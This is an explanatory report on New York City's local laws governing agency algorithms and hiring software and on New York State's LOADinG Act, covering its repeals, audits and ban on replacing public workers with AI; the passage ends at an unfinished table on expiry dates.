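# New York City's Algorithm Laws and New York State's LOADinG Act

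## How New York City oversees the algorithms its own agencies use

New York City and New York State both have laws on the use of software to make decisions about people. The City Council passes local laws, which the mayor may sign or veto. If the mayor neither signs nor vetoes a bill, it becomes law after thirty days. The State Legislature passes statutes and sends them to the governor. A state statute can bind the city, but a local law has no force over state agencies.

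Two of the city's laws concern its own agencies. Local Law 49 of 2018 set up a temporary task force, and Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and requires bias audits of hiring software. The state Legislature wrote the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, for state agencies in 2024 and has since extended part of it to local governments.

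An automated decision system, the subject of most of these laws, is software that makes government decisions or helps officials make them. For example, families rank the public high schools they want, and a program uses the rankings and the admission rules to assign each pupil a seat. A program that scores case files also counts if a caseworker reads the highest scores first, even though the caseworker makes every later decision. It is harder to decide how broadly to define the term, and the city had trouble with this from the start of its first attempt at oversight.

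### The task force of 2018

That attempt began with a much stronger bill. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, proposed requiring agencies to publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test it. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the results such systems produced, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history of the episode from the AI Now Institute, a research group. Two weeks after he proposed the bill, ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyze complex DNA samples in thousands of criminal cases.

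The source-code requirement stayed in the bill for less than four months. On December 7, 2017, the committee amended the bill to call for a task force instead of published code, according to the legislative record in the New York City Council's *Automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017). The full Council passed the amended bill four days later, and it became law in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

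The most likely reasons for the retreat appear in the text that replaced the original. The New York City Council's *Local Law 49 of 2018* (2018) twice limits disclosure to protect proprietary information, law enforcement operations and public safety. Code that an agency buys from a vendor is usually proprietary, and publishing a policing tool's code might help people evade the tool. Publishing code also would not have fully explained the behavior of a machine-learning system, which depends on its training data as well.

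The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

- which systems deserve special procedures;
- how a person affected by a decision could obtain an explanation of it;
- how the city could find out whether a system falls disproportionately on people of a particular race, age, gender, disability, immigration status or other listed category;
- what to do for people whom such a system harms;
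- what to publish so that outsiders can assess how each system works;
- whether the city could feasibly archive old systems and their data.

The city did not have to follow the task force's recommendations, because the Council wrote in the law's closing clause that "nothing herein shall require compliance" with them.

De Blasio convened the group in May 2018. By the time it reported, it had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers with other jobs. They disagreed early about what to study. Local Law 49 defines an automated decision system as a computerized algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions," and the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) observed that, read literally, this covers a clerk's use of a spreadsheet to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it would not exclude anything important. Others thought such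 a broad definition would draw attention away from the systems the Council had in mind and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. After months of discussion, they had not agreed on an alternative and instead proposed that the city rank its systems by priority, based on factors such as the size of the possible harm, the use of personal information and how easily someone could explain the system.

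The second dispute was over access to the city's systems. Some members believed strongly that they could not recommend rules for these systems without looking at some of them. Others answered that it was hard to say which tools met the definition, and that privacy, security and vendors' rights were obstacles. The group eventually agreed on a procedure for legal review and saw four examples, one each from the city's police, fire, education and transportation departments. Four examples are a thin basis for advising an entire city government, and the advice is correspondingly general. The task force conceded that consensus had sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity."

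Its report, which de Blasio released on November 19, 2019, recommended a central body to write citywide policy, help agencies identify their highest-priority systems, collect and publish information about them, and develop a way to test for disproportionate impact. Members could not agree whether this body should have enforcement powers. The same day the report was released, the mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order. The city later discontinued the post, as City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported.

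The critics' shadow report appeared two weeks after the official report. Richardson and the other contributors, most of them from advocacy and research organizations, had written it before they could read the task force's report, so they criticized the process. The task force had no website until six months after its appointment, and the site did not carry a full list of members until February 2019. The first public forum took place at the end of April 2019, nearly a year into the work. The two reports' accounts of what came next are hard to reconcile. The task force counted six community sessions across all five boroughs, while Richardson recorded three community meetings that summer, in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx, and noted that the website gave the public no information about them. The contributors were not neutral, since several of their organizations had campaigned for a tougher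 process, but their dates are specific, and Meredith Whittaker, a task force member, endorsed the shadow report.

### The yearly list of algorithmic tools

In April 2019, while the task force was still at work, the AI Now Institute compiled its own chart of systems known to be in use in the city. Local Law 35 later made the agencies responsible for listing such systems. The Council passed the bill in December 2021 and it became law in January 2022, which is why some city documents call it Local Law 35 of 2021.

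The New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) covers "algorithmic tools," a narrower category than the one the task force had been unable to work with. It expressly excludes calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and electronic communications, along with tools for purely internal business such as ordering office supplies. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which runs the reporting process, applies a three-part test to the rest. Agencies have to report a tool only if it uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method; it makes or assists in decisions about policies and their implementation; and those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

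Each agency must file by December 31, covering every tool it used at least once in the prior calendar year. For each one it gives:

- the name and a brief description;
- the purpose;
- the type of data and where the data come from;
- how the agency uses the output;
- any vendor's involvement;
- the month and year of first use, if known.

The technology office compiles the entries and sends them to the mayor and the speaker of the Council by March 31. An agency must withhold information if its release would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The law sets no penalty for leaving a tool out and gives nobody the power to inspect a tool or stop its use.

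The totals have risen every year, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026):

| Calendar year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Fifty-eight agencies took part in the latest round, and 39 of them reported no tools. The health department reported the most, with 17, followed by the Mayor's Office with 12. The Police Department reported three.

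These figures don't necessarily show growth in the use of algorithms, because the number of participating offices has also changed. In October 2024 Alex Foard, testifying for the technology office, told the Council that the office had worked with 45 agencies the previous year and had recently invited 24 more offices to join, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). But the two offices that reported for the first time in 2025 contributed only two tools, while the total rose by a net 31. Most of the increase must therefore come from agencies already taking part, which had either adopted more tools or become better at recognizing the ones they had. The date of first use in each entry can help show which.

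The individual entries are more informative than the totals. The Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, lists a model it has used since May 2018 on open investigations of abuse and neglect. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates each child's likelihood of having a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and the case is given the score of the child at highest risk. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000, so it ranks cases by score to choose which to review. The reviewers look for gaps in documentation and practice and raise them with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. According to the entry, the agency trained the model on 815,284 observations from its own closed investigations and tested it on another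 205,241.

A parent under investigation could learn from this entry that the model exists, what it predicts, and that the agency says it plays no part in decisions about services for the family beyond the choice of cases for extra review. The entry does not show how well the model works, because it has no error rate and no comparison of results by race or neighborhood. Local Law 35 does not require either. The law also does not give the parent a right to an explanation or an appeal, two of the subjects on which the Council had asked the task force for advice.

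The list is not an inventory of the city's artificial intelligence either. Foard told the Council that the law covers some algorithmic tools that are not AI and leaves out some uses of AI. A writing assistant that staff use for internal memos would presumably be left out.

### The 2023 audit and the GUARD Act

The State Comptroller, New York State's elected chief auditor, can also audit the city's agencies. In February 2023 Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city had governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. It sampled four agencies, those responsible for children's services, police, education and buildings. DiNapoli concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report certain uses of AI once a year, but the auditors, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wrote that "there were no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI."

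The Department of Buildings is an example of how AI use can fall outside a reporting rule. Its officials told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. Yet The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the department let the inspectors who carry out its facade safety program use AI tools to spot defects, in addition to the hands-on inspection, and did not require them to disclose it. Local Law 35 covers tools that "the agency has used," and it is unclear whether an inspector's own software qualifies. The department reported no tools for 2025.

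On November 25, 2025 the Council passed three bills together as the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure Act, or GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to build a framework for the city's algorithms. All three bills became law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*, a listing on a site that tracks Council legislation, gives their numbers:

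| Bill | Local law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intro 199-A | 188 of 2025 | An Office of Algorithmic Accountability |
| Intro 926-A | 193 of 2025 | Minimum standards for agencies' use of AI |
| Intro 1024-A | 195 of 2025 | A public list of the AI systems the office has assessed |

The first bill, which passed 48 to 0, sets out most of the office's duties. According to the summary in the New York City Council's *Introduction 199* (2024), the office must assess the risks of an agency's planned use of a tool before the agency deploys it. It must also run a public platform for questions and comments about specific tools, set up a complaints procedure, take corrective action and report a summary of its assessments to the mayor and the Council. The second bill requires the office to write the basic standards that agencies must meet when they develop, buy or use AI that affects the public.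 The office is also to take over the yearly reporting under Local Law 35, according to the sponsors in the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

The task force had recommended much of this six years earlier, when it proposed a central body. The important addition is corrective action, because the task force had disagreed over whether that body should have any enforcement power.

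Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reported advocates' objection that the package set no standards for the use of AI and no criteria for audits. This seems to describe the package accurately. The Council ordered the office to write standards rather than writing them itself, so the law's protection depends on an office that did not yet exist. The Council's choice has some merit, because standards in a statute are slow to change, and the task force had advised the city to keep its rules flexible for that reason. But if the office is slow or timid, agencies will change little.

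The city administration had raised different objections a year earlier, to the first version of the main bill. At the October 2024 hearing, Foard warned that a new office might "unintentionally dismantle" the risk-assessment process the technology office was building and its arrangements for Local Law 35, and that the new office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199*, 2024). Jennifer Gutiérrez, the bill's sponsor, pointed out in reply that the mayor supported a similar state bill (citymeetings.nyc, *Discussion of Intro 199 and the proposed Office of Algorithmic Data*, 2024). The worry about duplication was reasonable, but the worry about disruption looks weaker in hindsight because state auditors found the risk-assessment process still in development in April 2026.

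The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), a smaller measure added in December 2025, orders a single study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect city employees in recruitment and in their daily work. The law expires once the city's technology department delivers its report.

### The follow-up audit and the unfinished office

In 2023, DiNapoli's auditors recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify the gaps in its existing policies, and create policies to fill them. In a follow-up report of August 27, 2026, they found that the city had partially implemented all three recommendations. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city had developed definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a citywide steering committee, and begun a process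 for assessing risk. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, created procedures to ensure data quality and monitor accuracy and bias, or defined acceptable use.

The auditors repeatedly raised concerns about how much of the system is voluntary. Agencies seek risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis," and the city relies on them to report their own tools. DiNapoli said that the city still had no complete inventory of AI and no formal process for public concerns. Ray Legendre, a spokesperson for the technology office, said that the office was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of tools in the March 2026 list. That list may still be incomplete, and Local Law 35 does not assign anyone outside an agency to check for tools the agency left out.

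The Office of Algorithmic Accountability could close several of these gaps, particularly the lack of a complaints process and of mandatory assessments. The administration of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, had until June to create it. City Hall told City & State over the summer that the office was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions for it, but as of the follow-up audit, City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans. In October 2026, the Council held a rare council-wide hearing on a new series of AI bills. Counsel for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, urged members at the hearing to address harms that AI was already causing New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026).

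## The LOADinG Act's impact assessments and human review, and what replaced them

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to list their algorithmic tools but not to test them. In June 2024 the state Legislature passed a much stricter law for state agencies, the LOADinG Act. It required trained people to oversee many automated decisions and agencies to test each system for accuracy and bias before using it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 21, 2024, but neither requirement ever took effect. The Legislature repealed both in early 2025, reenacted the testing requirement later that year for every level of government, and repealed it again in February 2026. Apart from its job protections, the law now requires only public lists, much like the city's.

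### What the 2024 act required

According to Quinlan's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*, the office of the bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said state agencies were already using automated systems to issue driver's licenses, award public benefits, process applications for low-income housing and review taxes. The act's definition was broad enough to cover all four uses. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) defined an automated decision-making system as any software that used algorithms, computational models or AI techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making." This included software that applied fixed rules and software that only recommended a decision. The definition excluded calculators, spreadsheets and similar everyday tools that did not materially affect anyone's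 rights, benefits, safety or welfare.

An agency needed "continued and operational meaningful human review" to use such a system in any function that:

- relates to the delivery of a public assistance benefit, such as cash, housing or child care assistance;
- has a material impact on a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare;
- affects a right that a statute or constitution provides.

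The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. The act called for control of "the automated decision-making process," which could mean checking every case or supervising the system generally. The human review requirement also applied to purchases, so an agency had to plan for review before it bought a system.

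The agency also had to complete an impact assessment, which the people responsible for human review had to sign. It had to repeat the assessment at least every two years, and before any material change that might alter the system's results. Each assessment had to include:

- the system's objectives and an evaluation of whether it could achieve them;
- a summary of its algorithms, its design and its training data;
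- tests for accuracy, fairness and discrimination by race, religion, sex, disability, lawful source of income and other characteristics, with remedies for any differences between groups;
- tests for cybersecurity, privacy, health and safety risks, and for foreseeable misuse;
- the sensitive personal data it needed, and how the agency used and stored them;
- the procedure, "if any," for notifying the people affected.

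Because of the words "if any," an agency could have complied by reporting that it notified nobody.

At least 30 days before putting a system into use, the agency had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses. It also had to publish it on its website. The agency could redact details that would endanger the public, invade someone's privacy or weaken its computer security, if it explained how it had decided to do so. Another exception covered systems that detect fraud, identity theft or other illegal activity. That exception could have hidden much of the evidence about software that flags people for benefit fraud, where an error can be especially harmful to the person flagged.

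If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the act required the agency to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The act set no threshold for bias and gave the agency no time to fix the problem while the system kept running. But the agency, or a contractor it chose, would have carried out the tests. The agency would have had a strong reason not to find bias, and publication was the only outside check.

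### Two rounds of repeal

The Legislature rewrote these rules through chapter amendments, which are follow-on bills that change a newly signed New York statute on terms the governor and legislative leaders agreed to before the signing. Because the governor can veto a bill, the Legislature often accepts a weaker law in return for a signature. Hochul has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors wider use of AI in government. The public can read the original law and its amendment, but the negotiations over them leave little record.

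The act has gone through four versions:

| | 2024 act | First amendment | 2025 expansion | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 674 of 2024 | 96 of 2025 | 711 of 2025 | 86 of 2026 |
| Signed | December 21, 2024 | February 14, 2025 | December 2025 | February 13, 2026 |
| Human review | Required for three kinds of function | Repealed | Mentioned only in the assessment rule | Repealed |
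| Impact assessments | State agencies | Repealed | All government agencies, state and local | Repealed |
| Agencies' own disclosures | One report to the Legislature | Yearly lists of employment tools, state agencies only | Adds yearly lists of other decision-making tools, state and local | Employment tools only, but local governments and public universities now included |
| Central state inventory | None | AI systems | Adds a second, for automated decision-making tools | AI systems only |

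The first amendment also repealed the act's short title, although people still use the name.

Gonzalez sponsored all four bills. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary of her memo, the first amendment was meant to streamline the accountability provisions and address concerns that some of them were unnecessarily burdensome. The memo for the 2026 amendment described it as "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter," which does not explain why the change was made.

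The concern about burden had some basis. Law360's *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* reported that former employees of the state tax department had warned that the 2024 bill could reach beyond AI to automated programs the department uses to spot possible tax problems. They were probably right, since the definition included software that applies predefined rules. The Legislature could have met that objection by narrowing the definition, but it instead removed the assessments for every system, including machine-learning models that decide who receives a benefit.

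The Manhattan Institute argues that closed-door negotiations twice removed the accountability rules while the protections for public employees' jobs remained and spread, turning a law on AI oversight into one on job protection. The legislative texts confirm that sequence but do not show who asked for each cut. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that Gonzalez has since blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency provisions. Gonzalez sponsored the amendments herself, but that does not contradict her account, because a sponsor may have to carry a chapter amendment to get the original bill signed.

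### Which duties ever fell due

No agency had to complete an impact assessment under any version of the act. The 2024 act gave agencies a year to prepare, until December 21, 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), the text of the first amendment, moved the start to July 1, 2025 and repealed the assessments on the same date. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403* (2025), an online copy of the statute, marks the section "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025." The human-review rule was also repealed on the day it took effect. The Legislature also repealed the requirement for a one-time report on existing systems before the report was due.

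The New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025) gives December 12, 2026 as the start date for the expansion's assessments. The 2026 amendment repealed them ten months before that date.

The one-year delay did not apply to the expansion's second inventory, so that requirement took effect as soon as Hochul signed the bill. Publication was due less than three weeks later, on December 30, 2025. Agencies were supposed to submit their information 60 days before publication, a date that had already passed, and the definition of the tools they had to report would not take effect for another year, so nobody could have complied in full. The repeal in February applied retroactively from the start of the expansion.

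The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), the bill that became the 2026 amendment, repeals the assessment rules outright. The Senate's web page *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) still shows them as law until July 1, 2028, which may mislead readers. The bill set that date as the general expiry date for the expansion, and the website's editors probably applied it to the repealed rules too.

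### A gap in the 2025 expansion

The expansion might not have required human review even if it had taken effect. Its section 503 required an impact assessment for any tool "permitted under section five hundred two of this article" with meaningful human review. But section 502, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. It did not permit any tools or mention human review.

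The gap probably arose during drafting. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) of April 23, headed section 502 "Use of automated decision-making systems by government agencies," which matches the section of the 2024 act that made human review a condition of use. A later version changed the heading to "Disclosure" but left the reference in section 503 unchanged.

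Section 503 required the signature of someone responsible for human review, which suggests that every tool needed such a person. Read literally, however, the section applied only to tools that already had human review, so an agency could have avoided the assessment by letting its software decide alone. The most fully automated systems would not have been tested. A court would probably have rejected that reading as absurd, but agencies would have had no clear rule until it ruled.

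The expansion would have applied to New York City. For example, the model that the city's child welfare agency uses to rank its open investigations might have had to undergo tests for accuracy and bias, with the results made public, subject to redaction. But section 503 covered agencies "seeking to utilize" a tool and did not clearly cover a tool already in use. A material change to the model would have been the most likely trigger for testing.

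### One program under the four versions

Suppose a state agency runs a rent subsidy that the state pays for entirely. The agency buys a machine-learning program to score each applicant's need, then offers the subsidy to those with the highest scores.

The 2024 act would have required that a trained official have the power to override the scores. The agency would have had to test the program for discrimination, send the assessment to the governor and legislative leaders, wait 30 days and post it online. If the tests had shown bias against disabled applicants, the agency would have had to stop using the program and the scores it had already produced. A rejected applicant could have read the results but would have had no new right to notice or appeal.

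The first amendment replaced all this with an entry in the state's AI inventory. If the agency used a fixed formula instead of the model, such as ten points for each young child and a cutoff at fifty, it might not need even the entry, because the inventory excludes simple rule-based automation. The 2024 act would have covered such a formula, which can turn people away as effectively as a model can.

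The 2025 expansion covered both the model and the formula. From December 2026, the agency would have had to list the program on its website and assess its effects. A city agency with a similar subsidy would have had the same duties. An official might also have needed the power to override a score, depending on how the agency read section 503. Under the 2026 amendment, the model again needs only an inventory entry, and a city agency's version falls under Local Law 35.

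### What remains, compared with Local Law 35

Section 103-e of the State Technology Law, which the first amendment added, requires the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) to maintain the inventory. The section defines an artificial intelligence system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. The system takes in information from machines or people, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. The definition includes machine learning, large language models, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI, but excludes basic calculations, basic automation and "if this, then that" programs.

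The system's use must also be capable of directly affecting the public, meaning it would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The statute's examples include decisions about policing, housing, hiring, education, health care, public benefits and child welfare, and the operation of emergency services and critical infrastructure.

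The inventory resembles the city's yearly list in most respects. The state entries follow the fields in NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025):

| | Local Law 35 | State AI inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an entry | Purpose, type and source of data, use of the output, vendor, date of first use | Agency, vendor, product, main AI capability, purpose and use |
| Yearly deadline | March 31 | December 30 |
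| Results for 2025 | 86 tools from 19 agencies | 19 programs from 13 agencies |

The city's entries are more useful to an outsider because they describe the data behind a tool. Neither law requires disclosure of error rates or results by group. The state's office has a stronger legal position because section 103-e entitles it to any information it requests from a state agency.

State agencies must also publish a yearly list of their automated employment decision-making tools, meaning software that materially automates or replaces human decisions about hiring, pay, discipline, promotion or dismissal. The first lists were due on December 30, 2025. The 2026 amendment extended the duty to "covered entities," which include counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and the public universities. The state disclosure rule therefore now covers hiring software used by New York City's agencies.

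The rule for local governments is weak. Section 402-a, in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026), requires them to publish a list only "to the extent feasible," and the same words qualify what each entry must contain. The rule for state agencies has no such qualifier. The first local lists are due on the December 30 after the section became law, which is December 30, 2026, based on the signing date of February 13, 2026 given by the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The section expires on July 1, 2028, which leaves time for only two rounds of lists.

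The 2024 act's list of excluded software closely matches Local Law 35's, down to the tools for ordering office supplies. The state may have copied the city, or both may have borrowed from another source. The Manhattan Institute's history, which draws on the sponsor's memos, does not name the city's algorithm laws as a model.

### The April 2025 audit and the first inventory

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who had audited the city's use of AI in 2023, published an audit of state agencies on April 3, 2025. It covered the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The uses it described included monitoring prisoners' phone calls. The legal blog Public Personnel Law (2025) quoted DiNapoli as saying that the auditors had found too little central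 guidance and "no inventory of what AI the state is using."

The auditors judged agencies against the AI acceptable-use policy that ITS issued in January 2024. The policy requires human oversight, but the state had no process for checking whether agencies complied, according to the Manhattan Institute. The lack of checks became more important after the Legislature removed human review from the statute, which left the policy as the main source of that duty. The auditors also described training as "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses of AI.

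The inventory appeared on December 30, 2025, and the prediction was correct. New York Focus found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything. They reported 19 programs, including Google Translate for forms, companion robots for lonely older people, software that verifies documents at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and a job-matching platform at the Labor Department.

The inventory omits several well-known systems. It does not list the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department has used to detect fraud since 2010. It includes nothing from the State Police, who use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, although the state's homeland security agency reported the same service. It also omits chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments. Onondaga County's department, one of the seven, said it would take part in the next round.

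An agency may have followed the rules even if one of its systems is missing from the inventory. ITS may withhold entries for security reasons or under the state's public records law, and its director, Dru Rai, told legislators in February 2026 that withheld submissions might explain the short list. But ITS has not disclosed how many it withheld, so a reader cannot tell whether a system is absent because ITS withheld it, because the agency decided that it did not directly affect the public, or because nobody reported it. ITS could resolve some of these cases by using its power to request information, but it published the inventory with a warning that it had not "independently validated" the entries.

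When ITS revised its policy in June 2026, it dropped a rule that had required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to work with ITS on assessing the risks of their AI tools. Agencies must still assess those risks, but they now do so largely on their own. A spokesperson said the office had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reporting. The second inventory is due on December 30, 2026, the same day as the first local lists of employment tools.

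## The ban on replacing public workers with AI

When the Legislature repealed the LOADinG Act's rules on testing and human review, it kept the act's job protections, which limit how a public employer's use of AI can affect its staff. It also extended those protections from state agencies to nearly every public employer in New York, including New York City.

### What an employer may not do

The main text is subdivision 10 of section 80 of the Civil Service Law. The rest of section 80 mostly sets the order in which public employers lay people off, generally starting with the newest. In the New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment, an employer's use of an AI system may not:

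- affect employees' existing rights under a union contract, or the existing relationships among unions and between a union and the employer;
- result in "discharge, displacement or loss of position," including partial displacement such as a cut in non-overtime hours, wages or benefits, or impair an existing union contract;
- result in the transfer of "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to the AI system;
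- alter existing employees' terms and conditions of employment, their civil service status, or their membership in the group of workers that a union represents.

The ban on transferring duties is the broadest because it applies even when no worker loses a job or pay. Suppose five clerks sort benefit applications by urgency. If a machine-learning system takes over the sorting and the clerks move to other work at the same pay, the office has still transferred a duty.

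It is unclear whether "currently" refers to the day an employer introduces a system or the day the law took effect. Under the first reading, but not the second, an office could wait until the last clerk who sorted applications had retired and then automate the task. According to the Manhattan Institute, no court or agency has interpreted the key terms.

The subdivision sets no penalty and names no body to enforce it. The Manhattan Institute expects most challenges to go to the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), which rules on disputes between the state's public employers and their unions. The protections are a minimum set by statute, so a union can bargain for more but cannot give them up. A separate provision of section 80 preserves any union contract that gives employees greater rights, as the New York State Senate's *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions*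 (2025) shows.

### How the protections spread

The LOADinG bill had no employment provisions for its first year. Gonzalez, its Senate sponsor, added them in a floor amendment on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill. The New York State Senate's text of the 2024 act also barred the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees." Under that wording, an agency launching a new grant program would probably have had to assign people to process the applications, since employees ordinarily do that work.

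The first amendment to the act repealed the bar on future duties before it took effect. An agency can now give a new program's work to an AI system from the start, as long as staff keep their existing work. The same amendment moved the other protections into the Civil Service Law, where they took effect for state employees on July 1, 2025, and set them to expire three years later. Hochul had obtained the expiry date in a last-minute deal to sign the original act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024).

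The 2025 expansion added similar provisions to the Education Law for school districts and public universities. The drafters seem to have copied the wording for state agencies without adapting it. In the New York State Senate's text of the expansion, the provisions for schools barred the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state or any agency or public authority thereof," a phrase that would not ordinarily cover a school district's staff. The 2026 amendment corrected this and replaced the single provision for universities with separate ones for the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and community colleges.

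The 2026 amendment also greatly expanded section 80's coverage by adding counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts. Even without New York City, the state's municipalities and school districts had 452,298 full-time employees in 2022, more than 60% of them in school districts, according to the Manhattan Institute.

*Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a public-sector union, gives December 19, 2025 as the ban's start date for local employees. That date is correct because the 2026 amendment applied retroactively from the day the expansion took effect, although the expansion itself did not name cities or counties in section 80.

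### Which software the ban covers

The protections now cover more workers but less software than they did under the 2024 act, which applied them to any automated decision-making system, including software that followed fixed rules. Since the first amendment, they have applied only to systems that meet section 103-e's definition of an artificial intelligence system. Such a system must be capable of directly affecting the public and cannot be simple rule-based automation. The 2025 expansion would have covered most fixed-rule software again, but the 2026 amendment reversed this before the necessary definition took effect.

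The clearest example of software outside the ban is a benefits calculator that adds up a household's income, compares the total with a limit and works out the payment. The definition excludes basic calculations and "if this, then that" programs, so an agency could give the calculator work that its clerks now do by hand without violating section 80. It could also lay off the clerks, subject to their contract and the ordinary layoff rules. The 2024 act would have prevented both. An elaborate set of rules might be harder to call "basic," but the exclusion doesn't limit the number of rules.

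Suppose a city trains a machine-learning model on past violations to rank buildings for inspection by how dangerous they are likely to be. The model influences where inspectors go, and therefore public safety, so it almost certainly qualifies as an AI system. Whether the city may use it depends on who sets the order of visits now. If supervisors use their judgment to set the order, giving that choice to the model transfers a duty. If inspectors just work through a list of addresses, the model arguably takes over no employee's work. The hardest case is when supervisors keep the final choice but usually follow the ranking, because the statute does not specify how much of a task the model must take over before the task counts as transferred.

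The least certain case is a drafting assistant, such as a large language model that writes a letter denying benefits for a caseworker to check and sign. The definition names large language models, but a system must also at least "meaningfully influence" an outcome for the public. The Manhattan Institute notes that, on a narrow reading, the assistant might fall outside the definition because it doesn't make the decision. The institute expects agency lawyers to treat such tools as covered anyway, because wrongly treating one as exempt could bring a labor complaint, and caution has little downside for the agency.

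What the AI helps with probably matters. An assistant that corrects the grammar of a decision already made has little influence on the outcome, while one that reads the case file and suggests grounds for denial may have a lot, even though the caseworker makes the decision. The state does not seem to consider ordinary AI use by its staff forbidden. In April 2026 Hochul extended AI training to the entire state workforce of more than 100,000 people, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026).

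### New York City's employees

The ban now applies to the city as an employer, and the Council cannot override it by local law. Most of the tools on the city's yearly Local Law 35 list probably meet the state definition, because both laws focus on advanced software that affects the public's rights, benefits or safety. A union looking for possible violations could start with that list.

Since 2018, long before the ban applied to the city, the child welfare agency has used a model to rank open investigations, so continuing to use it probably transfers no duty that employees currently perform. But if the agency bought a second model to read the highest-ranked files and find the gaps that its reviewers now look for, it would be transferring the reviewers' work, even if it kept every reviewer employed.

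Teachers have a separate provision, section 2588 of the Education Law. It governs school districts in cities of more than one million people, according to the New York State Senate's *Seniority, retention and displacement rights in connection with abolition of positions*. In practice, that means New York City. The section's ban on transferring duties protects only "teaching and supervisory staff," so school secretaries and other employees would have to rely on section 80, which covers school districts generally. Neither provision names local public benefit corporations, the legal form of the city's public hospital system, so it is less clear whether hospital workers are protected.

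The city's law on the subject, Local Law 25 of 2026, is much weaker. It only orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect city employees. The Council passed it on December 18, 2025, the day before the state's expansion took effect. *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026) requires the city's technology department to include any feedback from employees and to consult the city's personnel department and the Mayor's Office of Operations.

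The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it. The law also does not require a count of jobs or duties lost to software, and it does not restrict the use of any tool. Still, the study covers some matters that the state ban does not, because employees could describe tools that make their work harder or monitor it more closely without taking any of it away.

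### The expiry date, section by section

Most of the protections clearly expire on July 1, 2028, but the text is less clear for those that the 2026 amendment added:

| Provision | What it covers | Does it expire on July 1, 2028? |
|---|---|---|
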